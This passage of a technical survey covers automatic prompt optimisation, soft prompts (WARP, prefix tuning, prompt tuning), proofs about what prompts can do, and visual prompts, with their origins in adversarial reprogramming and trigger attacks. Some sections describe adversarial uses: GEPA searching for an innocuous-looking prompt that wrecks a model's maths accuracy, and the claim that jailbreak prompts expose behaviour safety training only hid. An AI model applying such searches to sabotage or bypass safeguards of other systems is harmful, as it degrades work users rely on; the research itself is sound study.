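| the (current) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0 |
| atmosphere | (0.8, −0.3) | 1.9 | +1.7 |
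| dialogue | (0.5, −0.6) | 1.6 | +1.4 |
| table | (0.1, 0.5) | −0.3 | −0.5 |

AutoPrompt ranks candidates by the third column, since subtracting the current token's score from all of them would not change the order. The estimates are accurate only for small changes to the embedding, and swapping tokens is a large change, so AutoPrompt then runs the best 10 to 100 candidates through the model. If "atmosphere" actually raises the log-probability by 0.1 and "dialogue" by 0.6, AutoPrompt chooses "dialogue". In practice, it averages the gradient over a batch of reviews and checks the candidates on a separate batch.

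Shin and colleagues call their search a variant of the one Wallace and colleagues used in their attack, and they kept the term "trigger tokens". Eric Wallace and Sameer Singh co-wrote both papers. A trigger pushes every input towards the same answer, whereas AutoPrompt's search favours tokens that lead the model to the correct answer for each input, so the frozen model has to do the classifying, as in reprogramming. Shin and colleagues seem to have reached this idea independently, as their discussion of related methods does not mention reprogramming. Researchers later used the token search in attacks again.

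These are the test accuracies on the standard set of film reviews:

| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 63.2% | 85.2% |
| AutoPrompt | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Linear probe | 83.4% | 88.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 93.5% | 96.7% |

AutoPrompt performs far better than the researchers' one handwritten prompt, but only about as well as a linear probe. The best prompt for RoBERTa put words that a person would be unlikely to choose, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", between the review and the blank the model fills in.

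In a second test, BERT had to complete facts, such as a person's place of birth. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), Jiang, Xu and colleagues had already raised accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6% by taking phrasings from Wikipedia, paraphrasing prompts and combining the answers. Their best single prompt for each type of fact reached 34.1%, and AutoPrompt's reached 43.3%. The change in accuracy varied widely by type of fact. For the kind of music an artist plays, accuracy rose from under 1% with the manual prompt to 55%, but for the country or region that a city is the capital of, it fell from 74% to 40%.

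Shin and colleagues conclude that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier tests had shown. That is plausible, but they searched for each prompt using up to 1,000 known facts, and they report that on unbalanced data a prompt often just makes the most common answer more likely. They kept names and known answers out of the prompts, so a prompt could not simply state an answer, but it could still favor common ones. On two other tasks, detecting paraphrases and judging whether one sentence follows from another, neither manual nor learned prompts did much better than chance.

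### Learning the vectors themselves

In *WARP* (Word-level Adversarial ReProgramming), Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May (2021) stopped requiring prompts to consist of real tokens. They say that the 2018 attack on image classifiers inspired the method. WARP is the clearest case of a language-model method that descends from adversarial reprogramming. They describe prefix tuning, a similar method for generating text, as parallel work.

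WARP looks up the embeddings of a review as usual and leaves them alone, just as the 2018 frame left the digit alone. Around them, at fixed positions, it places trainable vectors of the same length, along with the embedding of a mask token, which marks the blank. The frozen model turns all this into an output vector at the blank. Ordinarily, it would compare that vector with the embedding of every word in the vocabulary to decide which word fits. WARP compares it with one trainable vector per class instead. If T(x) is the review with everything inserted, f(T(x)) the output at the blank and v_y the vector for class y, then

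P(y|x) = exp(v_y · f(T(x))) / Σ_i exp(v_i · f(T(x)))

with the sum running over all classes. If the dot product is 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the probability of "positive" is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88.

Training minimises −log P(y|x) over the labelled examples. (The paper's formula shows a maximisation, but its text describes minimising the loss.) Since the prompt vectors can take any value, gradient descent can adjust them directly, without a search. Only the prompt vectors and class vectors change. Each has 1,024 numbers in the version of RoBERTa that Hambardzumyan and colleagues used, so twenty prompt vectors and three class vectors have 23,552 trainable values in total, compared with 355 million parameters in the model itself.

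On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, WARP scored 81.6 with fewer than 25,000 trainable values per task. The fully fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 88.1, which is 6.5 points higher. WARP did beat every entry on the public leaderboard that trained fewer than 25 million values, but that comparison flatters it. The leaderboard entry for adapters, for example, used BERT, a weaker model. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also compared methods on RoBERTa alone, using the development sets, and there adapters did clearly better:

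| What is trained | Trainable values | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | up to 3,072 | 71.0 |
| Class vectors only | up to 3,072 | 72.4 |
| Class vectors and 1 prompt vector | up to 4,096 | 78.8 |
| Class vectors and 8 prompt vectors | about 11,000 | 82.1 |
| Class vectors and 20 prompt vectors | under 25,000 | 84.8 |
| Adapters | 3 million | 88.3 |
| All weights | 355 million | 88.9 |

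Using class vectors alone amounts to a linear probe at the blank, so the rise from 72.4 to 84.8 comes from the learned input. The gain varies considerably by task. On film reviews, class vectors alone reach 89.8%, and adding twenty prompt vectors raises this to 96.0%, almost the same as fine-tuning. On MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy rises from 70.9% to 88.2%.

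WARP also reached 75.8% on RTE, one of the tasks where AutoPrompt had stayed near chance. In RTE, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. This result suggests that AutoPrompt was limited largely by its search over words and its fixed answer words, rather than by the frozen model.

With only 32 training examples, the results are less clear. Hambardzumyan and colleagues used a smaller model, ALBERT, started the vectors from hand-written prompts, trained 20 versions and took a majority vote. On the RTE test set, WARP effectively tied with GPT-3, scoring 69.1% against 69.0%, though GPT-3 was slightly ahead on the development set. GPT-3 is a far larger model, but it received the examples as text and was not trained on them. On CommitmentBank, another sentence-pair task, WARP's accuracy was 82.4% and GPT-3's was 75.6%. A method called iPET beat both on RTE (70.8%) and CommitmentBank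 (88.8%), but it trains all of ALBERT's weights and uses 20,000 extra unlabelled examples.

This freedom makes the learned vectors hard to interpret. Hambardzumyan and colleagues looked up the words closest to each vector and found no prompt vector with a meaning related to its task. Some of the class vectors made more sense. The one for negative reviews was close to "defective" and the one for contradiction was close to "Unless", although another class vector was close to "470".

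Many tasks can share one copy of the model, as Elsayed and colleagues had hoped. A hundred two-class tasks with ten prompt vectors each would add about 1.2 million values to RoBERTa's 355 million, while a hundred fine-tuned copies would contain 35.5 billion. The model can even process inputs for different tasks in the same batch, because only the added vectors differ between tasks.

### Letting language models rewrite the prompt

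Customers who can only send text to a commercial model cannot use AutoPrompt or WARP, so most recent methods have a language model write the prompt in ordinary language, test it and revise it. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) lists AutoPrompt as an early method of automatic prompt optimisation, followed by several that use no gradients. APE has a model propose instructions from examples. OPRO shows the model earlier instructions with their scores before it proposes new ones, and ProTeGi adds written criticism of the mistakes. InstructZero is a hybrid that searches over soft prompts for an open model, which turns each of them into written instructions for a closed model.

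Later studies most often use GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) for comparison. GEPA starts by running a simple prompt on a few training examples. A language model then reads the prompt, the resulting reasoning and answers, and written feedback on the errors, and proposes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on the same examples, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool of prompts.

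GEPA keeps a prompt with a lower average score if it solves a validation question that the others cannot. For example, if prompt A solves questions 1 to 6 and prompt B solves only 1 to 3 and 7, a greedy search would drop B, but GEPA keeps it because it solves question 7. GEPA then picks the next prompt to revise at random, favouring those that do best on the most questions. In the researchers' tests on four tasks, this rule gained 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the best average.

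Across six tasks, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, by 9.6 points and that of GPT-4.1 Mini by 12.2. MIPROv2, an optimiser that looks for good combinations of instructions and solved examples, raised these scores by 2.6 and 5.6 points. Agrawal and colleagues also tried GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. It raised Qwen3 8B's average score by 3.7 points using 24,000 trial runs per task, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. But GRPO scored higher than GEPA on competition mathematics, 38% to 32%.

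Nearly two thirds of the gain on GPT-4.1 Mini came from two of the six tasks. The larger gain was on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, and where accuracy rose from 38% to 69%. The starting prompt for the second search was only an instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary of what the model had found so far. GEPA's prompt included an instruction to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gave the population of a parish and the question was about the whole region, the model should search for the region. A person who knew the system could have written this useful advice. Because the gain is measured against a bare prompt, it does not show that GEPA writes better prompts than a careful human author.

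Later tests have found smaller and less consistent gains. When Zhou and Cheng ran GEPA on five benchmarks with two small open models, it beat the unoptimised prompt in only five of ten cases, and the models' average scores rose from 19.4 to 21.3 and from 41.4 to 43.0. Their own method generates many prompts before fully testing any. One version improved on the starting prompt in all ten cases, and their largest gain was 11.2 points.

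Some of the differences between optimisers are probably noise. In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) tested each prompt five times and warn that gains from a single run can fall within random variation. Their optimiser, ReAPO, is a single language-model agent that reads the failures and edits the prompt for a few rounds. It roughly matched GEPA on six public benchmarks with two to seven times fewer trial runs, and cost $17 in total versus $65 for GEPA.

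Prompt optimisation sometimes fails to improve the accuracy of newer models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) applied six optimisers to eight models, starting from a one-sentence instruction to find the best move. Four of the models improved significantly, and the largest gain was 7.6 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. No optimiser raised the average accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna, and one that added solved examples lowered it from 31.7% to 23.2%. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) also reports no gains on strong reasoning models, across four families of optimiser and five benchmarks.

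Strong models can still gain a lot when the task depends on information they lack. Dumitrescu and colleagues, who all work for the automation company UiPath, also tested GPT-5 on business tasks. ReAPO raised its score from 44% to 86% on scheduling meetings, and GEPA raised it from 57% to 90% on insurance claims. Neither method helped on customer-support routing, and GEPA lowered the score on product questions by ten points.

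In a further experiment, they gave GPT-5 only total scores, without the individual failures, when it optimised prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini. Withholding the failures lowered scores only slightly on public benchmarks but by 35 points on scheduling. They infer that GPT-5 already had the information the public benchmarks required. If so, much of what these optimisers do is write information about the task into the prompt, and the gain depends on how much of that information the model or the original prompt lacked.

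That would also help explain why the results often do not carry over. According to *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), revisions that help on one benchmark frequently fail on another. In the chess study by Lesort and colleagues, the prompt that helped Flash Lite most made five of the seven other models perform worse, though other prompts transferred well.

An optimiser can also make a prompt worse in ways its score does not measure. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026), a preregistered study, found that GEPA and two other optimisers raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 21 to 34 points. But the new prompts made the model reason at length before giving its answer in the required format. With a limit of 200 tokens, between 14% and 47% of responses were cut off before any answer appeared. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens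 solved that problem.

Reversing the score lets the same method search for harmful prompts. Agrawal and colleagues had GEPA search for additions to a prompt that would make a model fail at competition mathematics without contradicting the task or leaving out anything needed to solve it. The resulting prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%. It is readable and adds only trivia, such as the facts that honey never spoils and that the Nile is the longest river. The researchers found that the model ended most of its responses with the literal placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer.

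## Soft prompts for language models

WARP trains vectors at the model's input, but it also trains one vector per class at the output, which limits it to classification. Prompt tuning and prefix tuning, also from 2021, add nothing at the output, so the model can write its answer as ordinary text. Prompt tuning trains only a few vectors at the input, while prefix tuning trains vectors in every layer.

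Both methods work on transformers, the type of network behind BERT, GPT-3 and most other language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. Attention also mixes in information from the learned vectors, as if they were extra tokens in front of the text.

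| Method | What the user chooses or trains | Where it enters | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt | Real tokens | Text input | Text only |
| Prompt tuning | Vectors | Input embeddings | Embeddings, and gradients for training |
| Prefix tuning | Vectors | Every layer | Hidden activations, and gradients for training |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | Throughout the model | All weights |

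### Prefix tuning

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, started from the observation that context changes what a model writes. For example, "Obama" is much more likely to appear after "Barack". Some other context might make a model summarise an article or describe a table. Plain instructions did not get GPT-2 or BART, the two models they used, to do these tasks, and searching over words is hard, so they trained the context directly.

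In each layer of a transformer, every token has a key and a value, which are both vectors. A later token has a query vector, which the model compares with the earlier keys to decide how much attention each earlier token gets. It then averages the values in those proportions. In prefix tuning, the first few positions have no tokens, and their keys and values are trained numbers. For position i,

h_i = P[i] if i belongs to the prefix, and h_i = LM(z_i, h_<i) otherwise

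where h_i is the full set of keys and values at that position, P is the table of trained numbers, z_i is the token and LM is the frozen model. Every later position depends on P because it can attend to the prefix.

The medium-sized GPT-2 has 24 layers, and in each layer every position has a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each. A prefix of five positions therefore has 5 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 245,760 trainable values, compared with 345 million weights in the model.

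Training these values directly was unstable, so Li and Liang generated them from a smaller table with an auxiliary network, which they discarded after training. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Prefix-tuning*, argue that this step also ties each key to its value, since both come from the same source. They show that this shared structure reduces the number of examples needed to learn a good prefix.

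The main task was to turn a table of facts into a sentence, such as a description of a restaurant. These are the results for the medium GPT-2 on three datasets, in BLEU, a score for how closely the output matches sentences written by people:

| What is trained | E2E (restaurants) | WebNLG | DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 68.2 | 46.5 | 46.2 |
| Adapters, 3% of model size | 68.9 | 54.9 | 45.2 |
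| Adapters, 0.1% | 66.3 | 50.2 | 42.4 |
| Prefix, 0.1% | 69.7 | 55.1 | 46.4 |

Prefix tuning also beat fine-tuning by 2.9 points on average when there were only 50 to 500 training examples. It did worse than fine-tuning at summarising news articles with BART. A prefix with 2% as many values as the model scored 36.05 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with human text, while fine-tuning scored 37.25.

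Li and Liang also tried training vectors at the input alone. On the restaurant data, the score fell from 69.7 to 62.2 with ten vectors and was no better with twenty. They concluded that the input layer was not expressive enough, which was reasonable for a model of 345 million weights but turned out to depend on the model's size.

### Prompt tuning and the matrix [P; X]

In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained only the input vectors. They used T5, a Google model that takes one text and generates another, and turned every task into that form. For example, the model answers a yes-or-no question by generating the word for the right answer.

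Suppose the text has n tokens and each embedding has e numbers. The model looks up the embeddings and stacks them into a matrix X with n rows and e columns. The soft prompt P is another matrix, with p rows and e columns. Prompt tuning places P on top of X, which gives

[P; X], with p + n rows and e columns

and feeds the result to the first layer. With five prompt vectors, a 50-token text and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the model receives 55 rows of 4,096 numbers instead of 50.

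The training loop begins with a starting value for P, for example the embeddings of the possible answers. The program then takes a batch of 32 labelled examples, puts the same P on top of each one, and runs the frozen model. The loss is

L = −log Pr(Y | [P; X])

where Y is the correct answer text. The program computes the gradient of L by working backwards through every layer and uses it to update P alone. Lester and colleagues repeated this for up to 30,000 batches and kept the version of P that did best on held-out examples.

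The largest T5 has about 11 billion weights and uses embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 trained values, about one for every 540,000 frozen weights. A copy of the model takes up 42 GiB, while the prompt would take up 80 KiB at the same precision. Most of the experiments used 100 vectors, or 409,600 values, which is still under 0.004% of the model.

Prompt tuning saves storage rather than training computation, because every update still needs a forward and backward pass through all 11 billion weights. Training a 100-vector prompt for the largest model on one task took almost four hours on 16 of Google's AI chips.

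### The gap to fine-tuning closes with size

Lester and colleagues compared prompt tuning with fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, using T5 at five sizes:

| T5 size | Weights | Values in a 100-vector prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 77 million | 51,200 |
| Base | 248 million | 76,800 |
| Large | 783 million | 102,400 |
| XL | 2.8 billion | 204,800 |
| XXL | 11 billion | 409,600 |

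Fine-tuning was clearly better on the small models, but its lead shrank as the models grew. At 11 billion weights, prompt tuning matched even the stronger baseline of one model fine-tuned on all eight tasks together. Five separately trained prompts for the largest model averaged 90.5, and a majority vote among them scored 91.3. These scores are probably slightly too high because they come from the development sets the researchers used to decide when to stop training.

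Prompt tuning also did much better than GPT-3 with hand-written prompts. T5 Large with a soft prompt beat the full GPT-3, which has over 220 times as many weights. But the soft prompts were trained on full training sets of up to about 100,000 examples, whereas GPT-3 was given only the few that fitted into its text prompt. The comparison therefore shows the value of training on labelled data more than the value of soft prompts.

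The details of the method also mattered less for larger models. Most of the models needed more than one prompt vector to do well, with small gains beyond 20, but the largest gave strong results with a single vector of 4,096 values. Starting the vectors from the embeddings of the possible answers helped smaller models a lot, while random starting values worked equally well for the largest. Lester and colleagues suggest that a larger model needs less signal to produce a given behaviour.

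The way a model was first trained also mattered. T5 originally learned to fill gaps in text. A special marker replaced each missing piece, and the model had to write out each marker followed by the piece it replaced. Its training had never included text without markers or answers that didn't begin with one. Fine-tuning easily overcomes this, but a soft prompt often could not. Only the smallest and largest of the five sizes worked well. On many tasks, the three middle sizes never learned to give a permitted answer and scored zero, usually because they copied part of the input or wrote nothing.

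Before freezing T5, Lester and colleagues therefore trained it further to continue ordinary text, for a tenth as many steps as its original training. This helped at every size, though only modestly at the largest, which worked well without it. Good results with the smaller models depend on first changing all the weights to make the model easier to prompt. This is done only once, and the resulting model can be used for any number of tasks.

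### Unfamiliar data

A frozen model keeps what it learned in pretraining, so it might work better on data that differ from the training examples. Lester and colleagues trained a prompt on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and tested it on six other sets of questions. Prompt tuning and fine-tuning scored nearly the same on SQuAD (94.8 and 94.9), but on questions from school textbooks prompt tuning scored 66.8 and fine-tuning 54.3.

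Most of the evidence for a general advantage comes from that one dataset. On the other five, the differences ranged from 1.2 points in favour of prompt tuning to 1.8 against, with an average of almost zero. In a test of paraphrase recognition, prompt tuning was 3.2 points more accurate than fine-tuning when both were trained on questions from Quora and tested on sentences from the news. The two methods were about equal when the training and test datasets were swapped.

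Li and Liang had found a larger effect. On WebNLG test topics absent from the training data, such as athletes and politicians, the medium GPT-2 scored 45.6 with a prefix and 27.7 after fine-tuning, although fine-tuning was slightly better on familiar topics. With the large GPT-2, the scores on new topics were closer, at 47.7 with a prefix and 43.1 after fine-tuning. Adapters, which also leave the original weights unchanged, scored 48.3 on new topics with the medium model. The benefit therefore seems to come from freezing the weights rather than from using a prompt.

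### What the learned vectors resemble

To interpret their prompts, Lester and colleagues looked up the real tokens closest to each learned vector. The five nearest tokens often had closely related meanings, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". The tokens nearest to random vectors were not related in this way. The possible answers to a task also tended to appear near the prompt vectors, even when training started from random values.

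For a set of yes-or-no questions, many vectors were close to words like "science", "technology" and "engineering". About a fifth of the questions concern nature or science, so the prompt may partly prime the model for those subjects. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, by contrast, found no task-related neighbours for WARP's prompt vectors. But a whole soft prompt still does not read as an instruction, and nobody can work out what it will make a model do by inspecting its 100 vectors.

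### What a prefix cannot do

A prefix can change the output of attention, but within one layer it cannot change how much attention one word of the text gets relative to another. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived this limit from the formula for attention.

Take a text of two words, and suppose that one attention unit, called a head, gives the first word a score of 6 and the second a score of 2. (These are the scores after the exponential function in the attention formula, so they are all positive.) Dividing by the total of 8 gives attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the value for "cat" is (4, 0) and the value for "dog" is (0, 4), the output for "cat dog" is

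0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4) = (3, 1)

and the output for "dog cat" is (1, 3). The head mostly passes on the first word.

Now add a prefix vector with a score of 8. The total rises to 16, so the prefix gets a weight of 0.5 and the two words get 0.375 and 0.125. Both words have lost half of their attention, but the first still gets three times as much as the second. In general, if a is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, v is the prefix's value, and t is the original output, the new output is

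a · v + (1 − a) · t

The prefix shrinks the old output and adds a bias towards *v*. The text affects how strong the bias is, because *a* depends on the query, but *v* is the same for every text.

Suppose the new task depends on the second word instead. The outputs should then be (1, 3) for "cat dog" and (3, 1) for "dog cat". Setting v to (−1, 5) gives the right answer for the first:

0.5 × (−1, 5) + 0.5 × (3, 1) = (1, 3)

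But "dog cat" becomes (0, 4), which is even further from (3, 1). No other choice of v or a solves this, because one text needs a push towards "dog" and the other a push towards "cat". Fine-tuning can solve it by swapping the scores 6 and 2. A linear model is impossible to reprogram for almost the same reason, since the program also adds the same thing to every input.

A longer prefix can shift an attention layer's output in more directions, up to one per prefix vector. But with the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the model spread its attention over the prefix in nearly the same way for every input, so it made little use of the extra directions.

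A transformer with one layer and one attention head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning it to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, but training a prefix for the same task gave 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

Prefixes did much better when the model already had the necessary skill. Another small model learned four tasks at once: sorting digits in ascending or descending order, and adding one or two to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model performed one at random. A prefix for any one task raised accuracy on that task from about 25% to at least 90%. With a prefix, a deeper model trained on the same four tasks sorted the digits and added one to each with 93% accuracy, though it had never seen that combination.

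With prefix tuning, the deeper model reached only 1% accuracy on a task that required a new skill, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs in the sequence. To rule out a shortage of trainable values as the cause, Petrov and colleagues tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the old weight matrices frozen and adds to them the product of two much thinner trained matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the thinnest possible pair has 8,192 values, compared with almost 17 million in the full matrix. In a four-layer model, LoRA reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values stayed at 0%.

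The limit is less strict in models with several layers. The bias from one layer changes the inputs to the next, which can change where that layer attends. Petrov and colleagues show that this effect is still narrower than fine-tuning's, because the trained matrix that matches queries to keys stays the same. They note that their experiments used toy models and leave open how far the limits apply to large ones. A model trained on much of the internet has so many skills to select and combine that few practical tasks may be entirely new to it. That would also fit with prompt tuning catching up with fine-tuning as T5 grew.

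Petrov and colleagues also conclude that if prompts can only bring out skills a model already has, then a prompt that makes a model misbehave shows that safety training hid the behaviour rather than removing it. This is plausible for large models, but it again assumes that results from toy models extend to real ones.

### Proofs that a prompt can do anything

Several theorems seem to contradict these limits, including one in the same 2023 paper. Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens, and a model reads one token and answers with one. There are 10¹⁰ ways to assign an answer to each possible input. A hard prompt of one token has ten possible values, so it can select at most ten of these assignments. A soft prompt of one vector with ten numbers can list the answer to each input, and Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer that looks up the right entry.

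The two results are compatible because the theorem shows what a soft prompt could do with a suitable model, while the limit concerns what it can do with a given one. In the lookup transformer, attention only has to locate the prompt and the current position, so it never needs to change, which is not true of a model trained on ordinary text.

Later work extends both sides. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023), Wang, Chauhan and colleagues proved that there is a transformer that can approximate any sequence-to-sequence function that does not change too abruptly, given the right soft prompt. They also constructed datasets that a given single-layer transformer cannot memorise, however long the prompt. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), Petrov, Torr and Bibi proved that a single attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate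 any continuous function. For sequence-to-sequence functions, the number of layers needs to grow only in proportion to sequence length. *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* (2026) treats a transformer with fixed weights as an interpreter and the prompt as its program, and proves that prompts for simple subprograms can be combined to run more complex ones.

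These results show that attention does not in itself prevent a prompt from producing new behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence about existing models. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) objects that universality proofs use artificial transformers with weights designed to make prompting work, and it studies arbitrary transformers instead. According to *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), that study finds an upper bound on how much new information a model can take in through a prompt.

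Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, connect the limits to what a model learned in training. They argue that a model trained on many tasks behaves like a Bayesian predictor, which starts with probabilities for the possible tasks and updates them as it processes the text. A prompt is evidence about the current task. From this they derive conditions under which some prompt is optimal for a new task, and others under which only changing the weights is enough. The small sorting models fit this account well, since a prefix could select any task from training but could not add one that was missing.

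In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that soft prompts can make suitable transformers memorise any finite dataset. They prove that hard prompts of reasonable length cannot do this. For some sets of questions, changing the prompt alone cannot make any transformer produce every possible set of answers. They also show that finding the best hard prompt is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This helps explain why AutoPrompt relies on estimates and trial and error.

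### Descent from the attack or parallel invention

Soft prompts closely resemble adversarial programs, but WARP is the only soft-prompt method with strong written evidence that it derives from them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, who developed WARP, credit the 2018 adversarial reprogramming attack and reproduce an image from it.

Li and Liang trace prefix tuning to prompting, particularly how GPT-3 responds to instructions and examples in its input. They present AutoPrompt as a related method limited to real words, and mention earlier work that trained a vector to make a language model reproduce a given sentence. They cite neither the 2018 attack nor its extension to text by Neekhara and colleagues.

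Lester and colleagues don't cite those two papers either. They call prompt tuning a simplification of prefix tuning, but also say they developed it concurrently with prefix tuning and WARP. They discuss hand-written prompts and AutoPrompt as the earlier approaches they wanted to improve on. Adversarial reprogramming appears in their paper only in the title of the WARP reference, and their discussion of WARP covers its technical differences from prompt tuning without mentioning the attack.

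The researchers may have known of the attack without citing it, but other circumstances also suggest that they invented the method independently. Lester and colleagues list two more groups that published learned prompt vectors in 2021, and one that had trained a similar vector for small transformers in 2020. After GPT-3 showed how much a text prompt could do, training the prompt's embeddings was an obvious next step for anyone used to training networks with gradients. The idea of steering a model with an added token was older still. Hambardzumyan and colleagues mention that translation systems were already using such tokens in 2016 to select the target language or the level of politeness.

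Li and Liang, in their work on prefix tuning, and Lester and colleagues, in theirs on prompt tuning, both responded to AutoPrompt, which took its search method from a different attack, universal triggers. Research on attacks therefore contributed indirectly to the setting in which soft prompts appeared. The best-supported account is that prefix tuning and prompt tuning reached almost the same technique as WARP, but through work on prompting.

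### Soft prompts in 2025 and 2026

Soft prompts have since lost much of their popularity. Wang, Chen and colleagues report that the use of prefix tuning has fallen sharply and that LoRA and other methods have replaced it. They compared the methods on three classification datasets with two fairly small models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 3B:

| Model | Dataset | All weights | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
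| Llama 2 | GoEmotions | 32.7% | 36.2% | 5.6% |
| Llama 2 | DBpedia | 92.6% | 90.1% | 61.3% |
| Llama 2 | BigBench | 38.8% | 67.4% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | GoEmotions | 37.8% | 26.8% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | DBpedia | 94.4% | 89.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | BigBench | 67.4% | 61.4% | 52.0% |

Prefix tuning came last in all six cases, on average 21 points behind LoRA. However, the test was unusual in using only one training example per class. The researchers were also promoting a replacement for prefix tuning, and their larger experiments on mathematics and human preferences compare that replacement with LoRA but leave out ordinary prefix tuning. The results are good evidence that prefix tuning can be unreliable on newer models, but they don't show how large the gap is with plenty of data.

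Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness to competition for attention between the prefix and the text. In the two-word example above, the prefix had a score of 8 and the words totaled 8, so the prefix got half of the attention. In a text of 200 words with the same average score, the words would total 800, and the prefix would get about 1%. Training can raise the prefix's score, but then the prefix may take too much attention away from short texts. The problem is worse for models that write long chains of reasoning, because their output adds to the text and further reduces the prefix's share.

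This explanation differs from that of Petrov and colleagues. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that prefixes considerably changed the attention patterns of large models but still performed badly, so the main problem does not seem to be that prefixes can't change attention. The finding doesn't contradict the formula for a single layer, since a prefix can affect attention in later layers.

To remove this competition, they replace the prefix with a trained matrix in each attention layer and add the matrix's output to the normal result of attention. On the six tests above, this beat LoRA by 8.1 points on average. But the matrix no longer behaves like extra words in front of the text, so the method is closer to an adapter than to a prompt.

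Soft prompts also require more access to a model than sending it text, so someone who can only send text has to use a hard prompt. Someone who has the model's weights can usually use LoRA instead, and prefix tuning is not reliably faster to train than LoRA. In tests by Wang, Chen and colleagues, it was slower on the 7-billion-weight model and faster on the 3-billion-weight one.

Text prompts have also become more capable. Li and Liang argued in 2021 that GPT-3 could not learn from a large training set through its prompt, because it accepted only 2,048 tokens. That argument is much weaker now, because current models accept far longer inputs and a user can include hundreds of solved examples. Lester and colleagues' comparison with GPT-3 doesn't settle whether soft prompts or text prompts work better today, because GPT-3's prompt could hold so few examples. A fair test would use the same examples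 with one current model, once as text in the prompt and once as training data for a soft prompt.

Long text prompts also have drawbacks. Unless the system stores intermediate results, the model has to process every example again for each query, whereas a soft prompt takes up perhaps 100 positions. Yu and colleagues also prove that when a hard prompt is much longer than the task, a transformer will probably give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and end in the same token. Their experiments are small demonstrations, so this is a theoretical risk rather than a known fault of current models.

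The strongest remaining argument for soft prompts is that a single model can serve many tasks or users, each with its own small file, an advantage WARP already had. Li and Liang suggested training a separate prefix for each user on only that person's data, so the provider could delete one user's prefix without affecting anyone else. These files are easy to distribute but hard to inspect, so a user would struggle to notice tampering.

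## Visual prompts

After soft prompts worked for language models, researchers tried something similar with images. The input is easier to handle with images, because gradient descent can adjust pixels directly and anyone who can submit a picture can submit the result. However, an ordinary image classifier still needs a label mapping, which makes the output harder to handle.

The name "visual prompt" covers three techniques:

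- a learned change to an image's pixels, usually the same for every image
- learned vectors among the tokens inside a vision transformer, which is usually called visual prompt tuning
- a mark that a person makes to point something out, such as a click on an object or a box around it

One kind of visual prompt is a learned change to an image's pixels, which is the same technique as adversarial reprogramming. Visual prompt tuning applies soft prompts to images and requires access to the model's internals. A click or a box can also be a prompt, but it involves no learning. The developers of SAM, a model that outlines objects, trained it to accept these marks, so the marks don't give it a new task.

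In their survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often use "visual prompting" and "visual prompt tuning" interchangeably. They sort methods by whether the prompt enters at the pixels or at the tokens, which helps a reader work out what access a method needs. But they also put clicks and boxes in the same family as learned pixels, which groups reprogramming with quite different methods.

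### A learned border

In *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) set out to apply the idea of prompt tuning to images. The first version of their paper overlooked adversarial reprogramming, an attack introduced four years earlier. After readers pointed out the connection, Bahng and colleagues withdrew their claims to a new method and wrote that visual prompting for vision models is "essentially the same as adversarial reprogramming". Their tests on large models, above all CLIP, were still new.

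They resize every image to 224 × 224 pixels and add a learned border 30 pixels wide. With three colour channels, the border has

2 × 3 × 30 × (224 + 224 − 60) = 69,840

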